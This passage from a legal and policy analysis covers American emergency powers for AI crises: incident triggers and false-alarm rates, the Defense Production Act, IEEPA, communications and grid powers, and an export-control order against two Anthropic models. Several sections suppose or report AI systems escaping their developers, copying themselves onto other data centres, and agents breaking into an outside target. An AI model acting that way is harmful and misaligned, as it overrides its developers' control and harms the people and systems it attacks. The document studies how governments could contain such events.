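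After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute for law and AI, called for mandatory reporting and the ability to investigate serious incidents. The two chronologies support investigation more strongly than reporting, because an investigator with access to company logs could look for incidents that the company has not found or has not yet admitted to finding.

### Three kinds of trigger

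An incident report informs the government, but emergency powers come into force only after someone decides that the trigger has been met. A legislature can define that trigger by harm, AI capability or an official's judgement.

A harm trigger requires damage of a stated size, such as 50 deaths. Courts can check whether it has been met, and officials would find it hard to invoke falsely. But it allows emergency action only after the damage has occurred. In the four classes of crisis that Mengesha and colleagues use, most of the benefit of acting comes earlier, while there are still few copies of an escaped model or before a planned pathogen has been made. The threshold can also miss the incidents that give the most warning. The Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents could choose and break into an outside target, but it would have fallen far short of a 50-death threshold.

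A capability trigger works earlier, because it depends on what a model can do in tests. The Federation of American Scientists argued for this approach because incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. But a dangerous ability isn't an emergency in itself. A model that can find security holes is useful to the people who patch them, and once several companies have such models, the trigger is met permanently. Test results are also often unclear. In 2025, companies added biological safeguards against a danger they had not confirmed but could not rule out. A law that activated emergency powers on that basis might do so with each major release, while a law that required proof might never activate them.

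A trigger that relies on an official's judgement can cover situations that the law's drafters did not foresee. Under the Californian proposal, the state could order a shutdown when a system poses an imminent danger and its developer cannot or will not contain it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger passes. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court. The weakness is that the official who wants to use the power also decides whether its condition is met.

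The second half of California's test, that the developer cannot or will not contain the system, does a lot to limit this. It gives a judge a factual question to examine, and a company can defeat an order by showing that it has the system under control. In July, though, the state would not have had the information it needed to apply the test. The first half might have been met during the attack, but no official knew there was a developer to ask. OpenAI did not identify its agents until a week after the attack ended.

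So the three kinds of trigger work better together. A measured capability could decide which companies must keep logs and answer official questions within hours, and an incident at one of those companies could start an official review. Using the emergency power could then require a judgement based on facts that the law lists in advance. Listing those facts in the law, along with the power's scope and duration, would also leave courts with less to work out during a crisis.

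### Why most alarms would be false

Catastrophes are rare, so even a good trigger will usually be wrong when it fires. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. Suppose that 1 report in 1,000 describes the start of a catastrophe, that the trigger catches 90% of those, and that it misfires on 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 reports, 100 are real, and the trigger catches 90 of them. It also fires on 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of activations that are right is therefore

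$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.999} = \frac{90}{2{,}088} \approx 4.3\%$$

or about 22 false alarms for each true one. The Federation of American Scientists budgeted for between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, although it had capability reports in mind. At 1,000 a year this trigger would fire about 21 times annually, or once every two and a half weeks.

Catching more real catastrophes would barely make the trigger more reliable. Even if it never missed one, it would be right in fewer than 5% of activations. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 31%. Legislators who want a dependable trigger should therefore worry most about harmless incidents that resemble dangerous ones, such as a security test that has gone slightly wrong.

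The most important assumption is that 1 in 1,000 incidents starts a catastrophe, and nobody knows the real rate. Bonta speaks of 80 known incidents, and no one has reported mass deaths from any of them. If the rate were 1 in 50, there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing no catastrophe in 80 incidents, so the record suggests a lower rate but doesn't rule out 1 in 50. The record is also too short to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. The same trigger would be right nearly half the time at a rate of 1 in 50, but only about once in 2,200 activations at 1 in 100,000.

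This also affects how broad the reporting duty should be. If California added minor loss-of-control incidents, and reports rose tenfold with no more real catastrophes among them, fewer than 1 in 200 activations would be correct at the same misfire rate. Officials would probably find the minor incidents easier to dismiss, so the share of correct activations should fall less than that. Still, a broad reporting duty needs a much narrower trigger for action. Companies would also be less willing to report if any report might lead to a shutdown. SB 53 reduces that fear a little by exempting reports from the state's public-records law.

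### Matching the response to the evidence

A trigger that is right 4% of the time may still be worth acting on, depending on what the action costs. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *B* the harm that the action prevents if it is, and *C* the damage the action does if it isn't. Acting makes sense when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{B}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

When *p*, the probability that an alarm is real, is 4.3%, an action is justified only if its benefit in a real case is at least 22 times the harm from a false alarm. Telephoning the developer or ordering it to preserve logs easily meets that standard. Suspending a model that hospitals and banks use meets it only if the threatened harm is enormous. Some threatened harms are that large, so a trigger should not be dismissed merely because most of its alarms are false.

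If a second test, as accurate as the first and independent of it, examines the 2,088 alarms, it confirms 81 of the real ones and only about 40 of the false ones. About two in three confirmed alarms are then real, so the benefit of a justified response need only be half the harm of a mistaken one. But requiring both tests to agree misses 19 of every 100 real catastrophes, compared with 10 for the first test alone. Independence is also hard to obtain. If both checks rely on the developer's own account, as the ministers did in the European exercises, the second adds little. Government testers with direct access to the model would add more, and so would a victim's server logs.

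In a graded response, stronger evidence would justify stronger measures. Any plausible report would lead to calls and preserved logs. Independent confirmation would justify a more intrusive but limited measure, such as cutting off an agent system's internet access for a few days. Suspending a widely used model would be justified only if the report was confirmed and the developer could not contain the problem.

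Some dangers develop too quickly for those steps. If a model is copying itself onto rented computers, a government that waits two days for a second opinion may be too late to contain it. A short hold that expires automatically after, say, 24 hours is a reasonable compromise, because it reduces *C* without waiting for *p* to rise. Officials would have to resist renewing it out of habit, and the law could require new evidence for each renewal.

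The first step would have been possible on 16 July, when Hugging Face made the breach public. The Federation of American Scientists expected most of its reports to come from five to ten companies. An official with their telephone numbers could have asked each one that day to check whether its own agents were responsible, which might have shortened the four days before OpenAI found out.

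## The Defense Production Act

After an AI incident, American officials could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel companies to answer questions, or to get computing power or a model quickly, instead of relying on the companies' goodwill. Congress passed the act early in the Korean War with seven titles. In 1953 it let four of them expire, including the one that allowed the government to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Officials therefore cannot use the DPA to seize a data centre, but they can place orders, offer money and demand information.

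These powers come from Title I, Title III and section 705 of Title VII. The table draws on the Act and the Congressional Research Service's overview, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

| | Title I: priorities and allocations | Title III: financial support | Section 705: information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The president, or agencies to which the president delegates it | The same, though only the president may make the finding for purchases and subsidies | The president, or agencies to which the president delegates it |
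| Finding needed | That the order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | That industry falls short of what national defense needs; the president can often waive this | That the information is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act |
| What a company must do | Accept the order and put it ahead of other work | Nothing, unless it wants the money | Answer, or face a fine of up to $10,000 |
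| What protects the company | Immunity from damages for complying | The terms of its contract or loan | Confidentiality, in most cases |

Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace under Title I, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service describes this requirement as a condition on Title I as a whole, but the Act's wording is narrower, and an ordinary priority order does not require these findings.

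### Going to the front of the queue

Title I contains two powers. Under the priority power, a government buyer marks a contract as a "rated order", and the supplier must perform it before its other contracts. Defence agencies do this regularly, including for software. Under the allocation power, the president may distribute materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as national defense requires. The government used this power in the Korean War to divide copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. It has barely used the power since, according to research by James Baker, a former military appeals judge, cited in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

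Suppose criminals are using a public AI model to attack hospitals, and CISA wants to search hospital software for the security holes the attackers are using. It needs a capable model and a lot of computing power that afternoon. With a rated order, it could move ahead of a cloud provider's commercial customers. This would be legally easy because the provider already sells computing time. Section 707 of the Act protects companies that comply, so customers who lost service could not win damages from the provider, even if a court later found the order invalid.

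An unreleased model would be harder to obtain. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a rated order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise, and the developer could argue that this right covers a model it has not released. Some agencies have taken the view that the government can make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. Baker replies that if Congress had wanted that, it should have said so clearly in the law.

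### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic's contract, which TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says conflict between Pentagon and Anthropic* puts at $200 million, barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to agree to any lawful use. An Associated Press explainer at Courthouse News reported that officials threatened to end the contract, designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or invoke the DPA.

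Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have made. The first was for Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same model on different terms, while Anthropic could argue that the restrictions were part of the service and that it sold Claude to no one without them. Rozenshtein thought both arguments had weaknesses, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

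The second possible demand, that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, looks much more like ordering a new product. Rozenshtein compares it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge rejected in one case. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that supports court orders. The DPA expressly lets the government compel companies, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger legal position. But retraining would also have raised the unsettled question of whether the Constitution protects a company's training choices as speech.

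The same distinction would matter in a crisis. If a developer already gives selected testers a version of its model with fewer cyber safeguards, the government has a fair argument that that version is an existing product. If the developer would have to train one, the government's case is weaker, and the model might arrive too late anyway.

Rozenshtein also noticed that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, since a supply chain risk is a company too dangerous to buy from, while a DPA order implies that the country cannot do without it. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected on other grounds, arguing in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the Act to mobilise industry in emergencies and protect national security.

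On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to a New York Times article that Currier (2026) excerpts. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of military contractors' work, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order, finding both were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation the Pentagon had made under a different statute. Neither ruling settled what the DPA would have allowed.

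### Leverage without an order

Baker observes that a possible power can get results without being invoked. This makes it harder for courts to limit the Act, because they can review an order but will rarely see a threat that worked.

A disputed report from November 2026 concerns a threat of this kind. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia during a scandal, and he returned 11 days later. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on three people familiar with the matter, that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed using the DPA as leverage over Nvidia's board to bring Huang back. The Act gives nobody the power to appoint a chief executive, but an administration official told the Post that the government could use it to make Nvidia shift production to military projects,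 which would have cut into its profits.

The Pentagon says the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor his senior officials made such a proposal. The Post's sources and the Pentagon official who issued the denial are all unnamed, and the published accounts cite no document that would settle the matter. Even on the Post's account, it is unclear whether anyone conveyed a threat. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, which retells the report at length, adds that Nvidia's board did not see the discussions as a threat, according to a person familiar with its thinking.

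If the report is accurate, officials considered using their power over a company's production to influence who runs it. The production order might have been lawful on its face, because Nvidia's chips have obvious military uses. A judge who saw only the order would have had to infer its real purpose.

### Can a production law order a company to stop?

If an AI system escaped its developer's control, the government would want to curtail it quickly. The Act does not expressly authorize the government to shut down a service, so the argument for using the Act this way relies mainly on the allocation power.

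Under one reading of the Act, the president may allocate services and facilities to any extent that national defense requires, including allocating none to a dangerous use. Rationing always leaves someone with less, and Schadlow's *Rebooting Defense Production Act* quotes President Truman's 1952 remark that the law let him "accept curtailment in civilian production where necessary to meet defense requirements". The Act's definition of national defense also includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an order that stopped an AI system from attacking the power grid would serve a purpose that Congress wrote into the law.

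On the other reading, the Act only lets the government redirect things it needs. In Truman's example, civilian factories ran short of material because defence production needed it. When the government halts inference at an AI company, it may obtain nothing that a defence programme can use. An order taking a model off the market would also arguably control the model's general distribution, which the Act allows only after a finding that the model is scarce. It would be strange to call a model scarce when the government objects that too many copies are running. Courts have also become sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court used this principle, the major questions doctrine, against the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

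The second reading seems stronger against an order that simply tells a company to stop, but a more indirect order might be lawful. The government could allocate a particular data centre's computers to defence work, such as tracing copies of an escaped model, displacing whatever was running there. This would resemble its allocation of copper in the 1950s, provided the computers were actually used for the defence work. But it would not affect copies on other machines, and it would also displace the data centre's other customers.

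Even a legally doubtful order might work for a few days. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought a company in Anthropic's position would most likely comply under protest, because refusal can bring criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. Courts can sometimes do that within days. A few days of compliance could be critical in a real loss of control, but an official who invented or exaggerated an emergency could also take advantage of them.

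### Demanding test results and logs

Section 705 would probably be the most useful part of the Act in the first hours of a crisis. It covers "any person", so officials could question cloud providers as well as AI developers. After Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July, for example, the government could have tried to use Section 705 to make every large developer search its logs for the attack. The $10,000 fine for not complying would not worry a company with billions in revenue, and a House bill to raise it to $100,000 would hardly change that. A company might worry more about being publicly named for refusing.

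President Biden used the DPA's power to collect information for his October 2023 executive order on AI. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect reports on training, the protection of model weights, and red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. Until the department set its own threshold, the reporting requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a figure California later adopted. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly.

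President Trump revoked the order four months later, ending the programme before the department had completed that rule. The revocation left section 705 unchanged, so a later president could restart the programme without asking Congress. This makes the power flexible but a poor basis for long-term monitoring, because any new administration can also abandon the programme quickly.

Republicans had called Biden's use of the Act overreach. The best legal argument for that view is that section 705 covers information needed to enforce or administer the Act, and routine safety reports are only loosely connected to directing industrial production. The government could answer that it cannot plan for national defense without knowing what the most capable AI models can do and how well companies protect them. A demand for logs during an attack on the power grid would be easier to defend, because the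 Act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure.

### Money, and the meaning of "national defense"

Title III lets the government make loans, guarantee private loans, buy goods, promise future purchases and pay subsidies. Companies take part voluntarily. Title III is too slow for most emergencies. When the administration announced $150 million in October 2026 to increase gasoline and diesel output, the oil analyst Tom Kloza warned that refineries need "months and calendar quarters" to bring equipment back into service, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. New computing capacity would probably also take months. But before an AI crisis, the government could use Title III to buy secure computers for its own defenders or to pay for spare grid equipment.

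Congress attached conditions to purchases and subsidies under section 303. The president must first find that there is a shortfall, and projects above $50 million need an act of Congress. But the president can waive these requirements during a national emergency, or if he decides that action is necessary to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. Biden used the waiver in 2023, and Trump used it for several energy programmes in April 2026. Trump used it again for petroleum on 22 October, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

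That last decision came 12 days before the midterm elections, when fuel prices were high and the country already produced more gasoline and diesel than it used. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported a contribution to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties now use the law to subsidise favoured industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". Biden's use of it for clean energy is a Democratic example.

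The usual reply is that Congress itself did much to expand the Act's scope. The Act's definition of "national defense" has long included energy production as well as military production, and Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994 and protection of critical infrastructure in 2003. Congress has also provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, and some members complained during the COVID-19 pandemic that Trump was using the Act too slowly.

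This answers the charge that presidents invented the broad definition, but it does not justify the waivers, which let a president set aside the conditions Congress attached to it. The definition is probably already broad enough for AI, since it clearly covers an AI-enabled attack on water or electricity systems. The harder cases are those where the link to defence is real but the purpose is something else, as in the reported discussions about Nvidia.

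### A law that keeps expiring

Officials can use the DPA without declaring an emergency, but most of its provisions are temporary. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times since 1950, for periods ranging from a few weeks to several years. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again from October to November 2025. Congress then extended them to 30 January 2026, and later to 30 September.

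In early September 2026, Trump signed a stopgap funding law that extended the Defense Production Act (DPA) again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), set the new expiry date at 11 December. By early December, negotiators were discussing another stopgap into late March but had not reached a deal, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). That stopgap would presumably extend the DPA too.

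If Congress does not reauthorize the Act in time, the government loses its powers under Title I, Title III and section 705. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), a few provisions never expire, including section 707, which provides immunity, and section 708, which covers voluntary agreements among companies. A government that included rated orders in its AI playbook would therefore need a second plan for weeks when those powers have lapsed.

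The DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would extend the law to September 2031. It would also let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. In August the bill still had no Senate counterpart.

Under that trigger, Hegseth could not have credibly threatened Anthropic with Title I unless a declared emergency covered the dispute. But CISA would also have to wait for a declaration before placing a rated order to investigate an early warning. If presidents declare emergencies readily, the delay would be small, but the trigger would also do little to restrain them.

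## Emergency declarations and powers over trade, networks and electricity

An American president can declare a national emergency almost at will, because the National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency or require anyone else to agree that there is one. The U.S. Code's *National Emergencies* chapter requires the president to issue a proclamation, send it to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president could do this within hours of an AI incident.

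An emergency declaration only activates powers in other statutes, which the president must name. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush named laws on the armed forces and the Coast Guard. Trump's COVID-19 declaration in March 2020 let the health secretary waive some rules of Medicare and other health programmes. Congress has written no such statute for AI models, so officials would have to find an older law that fits.

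### How a declared emergency ends

An emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it during the 90 days before the anniversary. Presidents may renew an emergency any number of times, and Joe Biden was still renewing the 2001 emergency in 2023. A president can also end an emergency by proclamation.

Congress can end a national emergency by passing a joint resolution, and the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title provides a fast procedure for doing so. A committee has 15 days to report the resolution, and the chamber then has three days to vote. Until 1985 Congress could use a concurrent resolution, which needs only the approval of both chambers. The president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents of an emergency usually need two-thirds of each chamber.

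The Act also requires both chambers to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. In practice, they treat this as permission to vote if a member introduces a resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's report *National Emergencies Act*. The House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026), a bill from June, would instead require a joint resolution of approval for each renewal.

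That reform would do little in an AI crisis that lasts days. The conditions in the individual statutes matter much more.

### Foreign transactions

IEEPA is the broadest of the economic powers that a declaration can activate. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter sets four conditions:

- there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy;
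- all or a substantial part of the threat comes from outside the United States;
- the president has declared a national emergency over that particular threat;
- a foreign country or foreign national has some interest in the property or transaction that the order covers.

The president, or a department acting for him, can then give orders to any person or company under American jurisdiction. If a foreign criminal group stole a model's weights and ran them on rented American servers, the Treasury could freeze the group's payments and order the cloud provider to close the group's account and hand over records. A company that refused would face a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger, and people who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to 20 years. These penalties are a much stronger deterrent than the DPA's $10,000 fine. The president could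 not confiscate the servers, because IEEPA allows confiscation only of foreign property, and only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack.

IEEPA is poorly suited to a purely American accident. A model that escapes its developer in California is not obviously a foreign threat, and an emergency declared over foreign hackers would not cover it, because the law requires a new declaration for each new threat. Officials could look for a foreign interest among the company's customers or shareholders. A foreign customer's contract is probably enough to justify cutting off that customer. But if a foreign shareholder were enough to justify closing the whole service, a president could use IEEPA to close most large American companies, and a court would probably want clearer authorization from Congress first.

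Even when a foreign interest is involved, the president may not use IEEPA to regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of "information or informational materials" in any format. In 2020, federal judges relied on these exemptions to block restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers, or model weights that anyone can download, are informational materials. That exemption excludes some export-controlled items, which is one reason officials might prefer to restrict a model through export controls.

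### The tariff ruling

President Trump made the most ambitious use of IEEPA so far when he declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and then imposed tariffs on imports from all trading partners. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that none of the nine verbs that define the president's powers under the law, including "block", "regulate" and "prohibit", covers raising revenue. The government's case was also weakened because no president in half a century had read the law that way.

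This does not affect conventional uses, such as an order to stop serving a foreign customer, because "prohibit" is on the list. But a government that tried to slow AI development by charging a fee on computing power would almost certainly lose in court.

An order to shut down a model that serves only Americans falls between these cases. It would be a prohibition, but Roberts described IEEPA's verbs as tools for sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". He was explaining the list, not deciding a case about domestic software, so a later court could read the law differently. There also seems to be no precedent for using IEEPA against an American company's service to American customers, which would weaken the government's case after this ruling.

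The justices agreed less about emergencies in general. Only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, and only they wrote that emergency statutes are no exception to it. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case. So the Court has not settled how sceptical judges should be when a president stretches an emergency law to respond to an immediate physical danger, which the tariff case did not involve.

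### Executive Order 14420

On 26 August 2026 Trump declared an emergency over foreign-made equipment in the high-voltage grid. In the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), he wrote that data centres, AI and advanced manufacturing had increased the country's dependence on reliable electricity and the damage a successful attack would do.

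The order closely follows IEEPA's conditions. The foreign threat it addresses is sabotage, for example through digital backdoors in imported equipment. The energy secretary may prohibit a purchase, import or installation after finding that the equipment is linked to a "Covered Foreign Entity" and that the deal carries a serious risk, such as sabotage. Covered entities are mainly countries under an American arms embargo or sanctions, and others that the secretary judges to be acting against American interests. The secretary may also tell utilities to isolate, disconnect or remove equipment they already have, after considering the effect on the power supply.

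The main risk for AI companies is delay. The law firm Holland & Knight warns, in an analysis republished by Mondaq (2026), that the order may cover transmission upgrades for large customers such as data centres, and that a utility might have to change suppliers partway through a project. The implementing rules are due by 24 December 2026.

The order gives the secretary no authority over what runs on a data centre's servers. He could require a utility to disconnect a Chinese transformer that supplies a data centre, but only because of the danger the transformer itself poses. Disconnecting it to stop an AI model would use the emergency for a different purpose, which IEEPA forbids.

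The rules on installed equipment are probably the easiest part to challenge. IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property, and a utility that bought a transformer outright ten years ago may own it completely. The government could argue that a maintenance contract or a supplier's remote access, where those exist, is such an interest. It also has a precedent in a similar order that Trump issued in May 2020. According to Foley & Lardner's *Grid Security Redux*, the two orders differ mainly in which foreign actors they cover. But the precedent is weak because the Biden administration suspended the 2020 order for 90 days in January 2021.

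### Communications networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations in a wider range of emergencies than it does wire facilities. He may close a radio station or put it under government control after proclaiming a war, a disaster or "other national emergency", if he judges the step necessary for national security or defense. To close a facility for wire communication, he must proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States.

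The difference between the radio and wire powers dates from the 1940s. The radio power already covered any national emergency, as a Justice Department (1941) opinion described. Congress added the power over wire communications in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. According to the U.S. Congress report on that bill, the president had held power over both during the First World War, but that authority had lapsed.

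With the wire power, a president could order telephone and internet companies to close the lines into a data centre. The model inside would keep running, but it could not copy itself elsewhere or attack anyone over the internet, which may be enough for a first response. The radio power would do much less, because data centres rely mainly on fibre-optic cables.

The best objection to using the wire power is that an accident at an American company is not a threat of war. The president would have a better case if a foreign state were using the model, but officials may not know that in time, as the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises found. It is also debatable whether a data centre is itself a "facility or station for wire communication", since Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs.

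After the tariff ruling, a court would be unlikely to read the radio power as covering the whole computing industry. The power also mentions "devices capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", and every computer emits some, so a very literal reading would let the president put servers under government control in any national emergency. But the U.S. Code's *Telecommunications* title includes a note on the 1951 amendment that clarified these powers, and it describes their target as radio facilities an enemy could use for navigation.

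### Electricity

The two main emergency powers over the grid do not require a declaration under the National Emergencies Act. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order utilities and grid operators to generate, deliver or transmit electricity. The department must first determine that there is an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity, fuel or power plants. It can act without notice or a hearing. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the department can renew it repeatedly.

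The National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 emergency orders from the Department of Energy between 1977 and 2024, all for short crises such as storms and heat waves, and 61 in the two years since. Several of the recent orders kept old power plants open. In May 2025, a week before a coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered its owner and the regional grid operator to keep it available. According to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency' to justify keeping*, officials argued that the risk of blackouts and the electricity needs of data centres amounted to an emergency. The D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) noted that state regulators and the grid operator had already approved the plant's replacement.

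The appeals court struck down the order on 11 September 2026, more than 15 months after the department issued it. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the power "a narrow, last-resort backstop". According to the law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026), the section covers immediate threats to the power supply and does not replace long-term planning, and judges will decide for themselves whether an emergency exists. By the time of the ruling, keeping the plant running had cost $259 million, which its owner wants to recover from customers.

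Section 202(c) is therefore a poor tool for stopping an AI system. In a real shortage, the department could perhaps send electricity to hospitals first and leave less for a data centre. But the orders the section allows are about supplying power, including the "temporary connections of facilities" quoted in Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). The section does not mention cutting off a customer because of what its computers are doing.

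Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, comes closer. It applies to a "grid security emergency", which includes a malicious act using electronic communication that seriously disrupts the systems that keep the grid reliable, or an imminent danger of one. Once the president identifies such an emergency in writing, the energy secretary may order the emergency measures he judges necessary to protect or restore the grid. The orders expire after 15 days, and the secretary may reissue one only if the president makes a new written determination each time.

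The U.S. Code's *Conservation* title lets the secretary give these orders to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. A data centre that draws power from the high-voltage network is arguably a user. If AI agents were attacking the grid from a known data centre, the secretary could order the utility to disconnect it, and probably order the operator to shut the agents down. The secretary would need both orders because data centres have backup generators.

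A company's best objection would be that the emergency must involve the grid. The secretary could not use section 215A against a model that was hacking hospitals or helping someone make a pathogen. It is also unclear whether an AI system that attacks the grid without human instructions commits a "malicious act". A court would probably say it does, since the danger to the grid is the same, but Congress could remove the doubt with a short amendment.

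### Acting without a statute

If no statute fits, a president may claim that the Constitution itself gives him the power to act. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorised the seizure, and less than eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against him.

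Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion set out the test that courts still use. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. When Congress has been silent, the extent of his power is uncertain and depends heavily on events.

A president who ordered an AI company to shut down a model would say that Congress had been silent and that the danger could not wait. The company would reply that Congress has regulated emergencies closely, and that he is evading the conditions in IEEPA, section 706 and section 215A. In the tariff case, Roberts quoted Jackson on how emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". In Truman's case, it mattered that Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power in 1947. Congress has not rejected a power to shut down AI systems in the same way, and a bill that never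 gets a vote is much weaker evidence of what Congress wants. I think the company would still have the better argument unless the danger was immediate and obvious.

Some orders of this kind may already exist in draft. Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have prepared presidential emergency action documents: proclamations, executive orders and messages to Congress that a president could sign immediately after a catastrophe such as a nuclear attack. The current ones are secret, so outsiders do not know whether any concern AI or data centres. A prepared draft saves hours but gives the president no extra legal authority, and a court would apply the same test to it as to any other order. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from pointing out a bad legal argument before a president relies on it.

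### A domestic model on domestic servers

Suppose an American company trains a model, runs it on its own servers in Virginia and sells it only to Americans. The company loses control of the model, which starts copying itself to other American data centres. No foreigner is involved, the country is at peace, and the grid is working normally. The president could immediately declare a national emergency, but none of these powers clearly applies.

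| Power | Does it cover this case? | What would have to change | What officials could then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration under the National Emergencies Act, alone | No, it only activates other laws | Congress would have to pass a law for AI emergencies | Whatever that law allowed |
| IEEPA | Probably not, without a foreign threat or foreign interest | Foreign hackers steal the model, or run copies on American servers | Their accounts, payments and access to servers |
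| Section 706, radio | Very doubtful; it was written for radio stations | The model depends on radio links | Those radio links |
| Section 706, wires | No, without war or a threat of war | A foreign state uses the model in an attack that threatens war | Network lines into the data centres |
| Section 202(c) | No, without an electricity shortage | The copies cause a sudden shortage of power | Little directly; officials could send power elsewhere |
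| Section 215A | No, without a danger to the grid | The model attacks the grid, or is about to | Power to the data centres, and probably the model itself, for 15 days at a time |
| The president's constitutional power alone | Uncertain, and weak if Congress has set conflicting limits | The danger is so immediate that a court accepts it | Possibly the model itself, until a court intervenes |

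## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law rather than any of those powers when officials wanted an American company to withdraw two AI models. The models went offline worldwide within hours, although nobody had declared an emergency or asked Congress for new powers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

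### A licence requirement by letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. BIS normally changes licence requirements by publishing a rule, but it can also tell a single company that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk and now need a licence. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately and needs no public rulemaking because existing regulations already authorise it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

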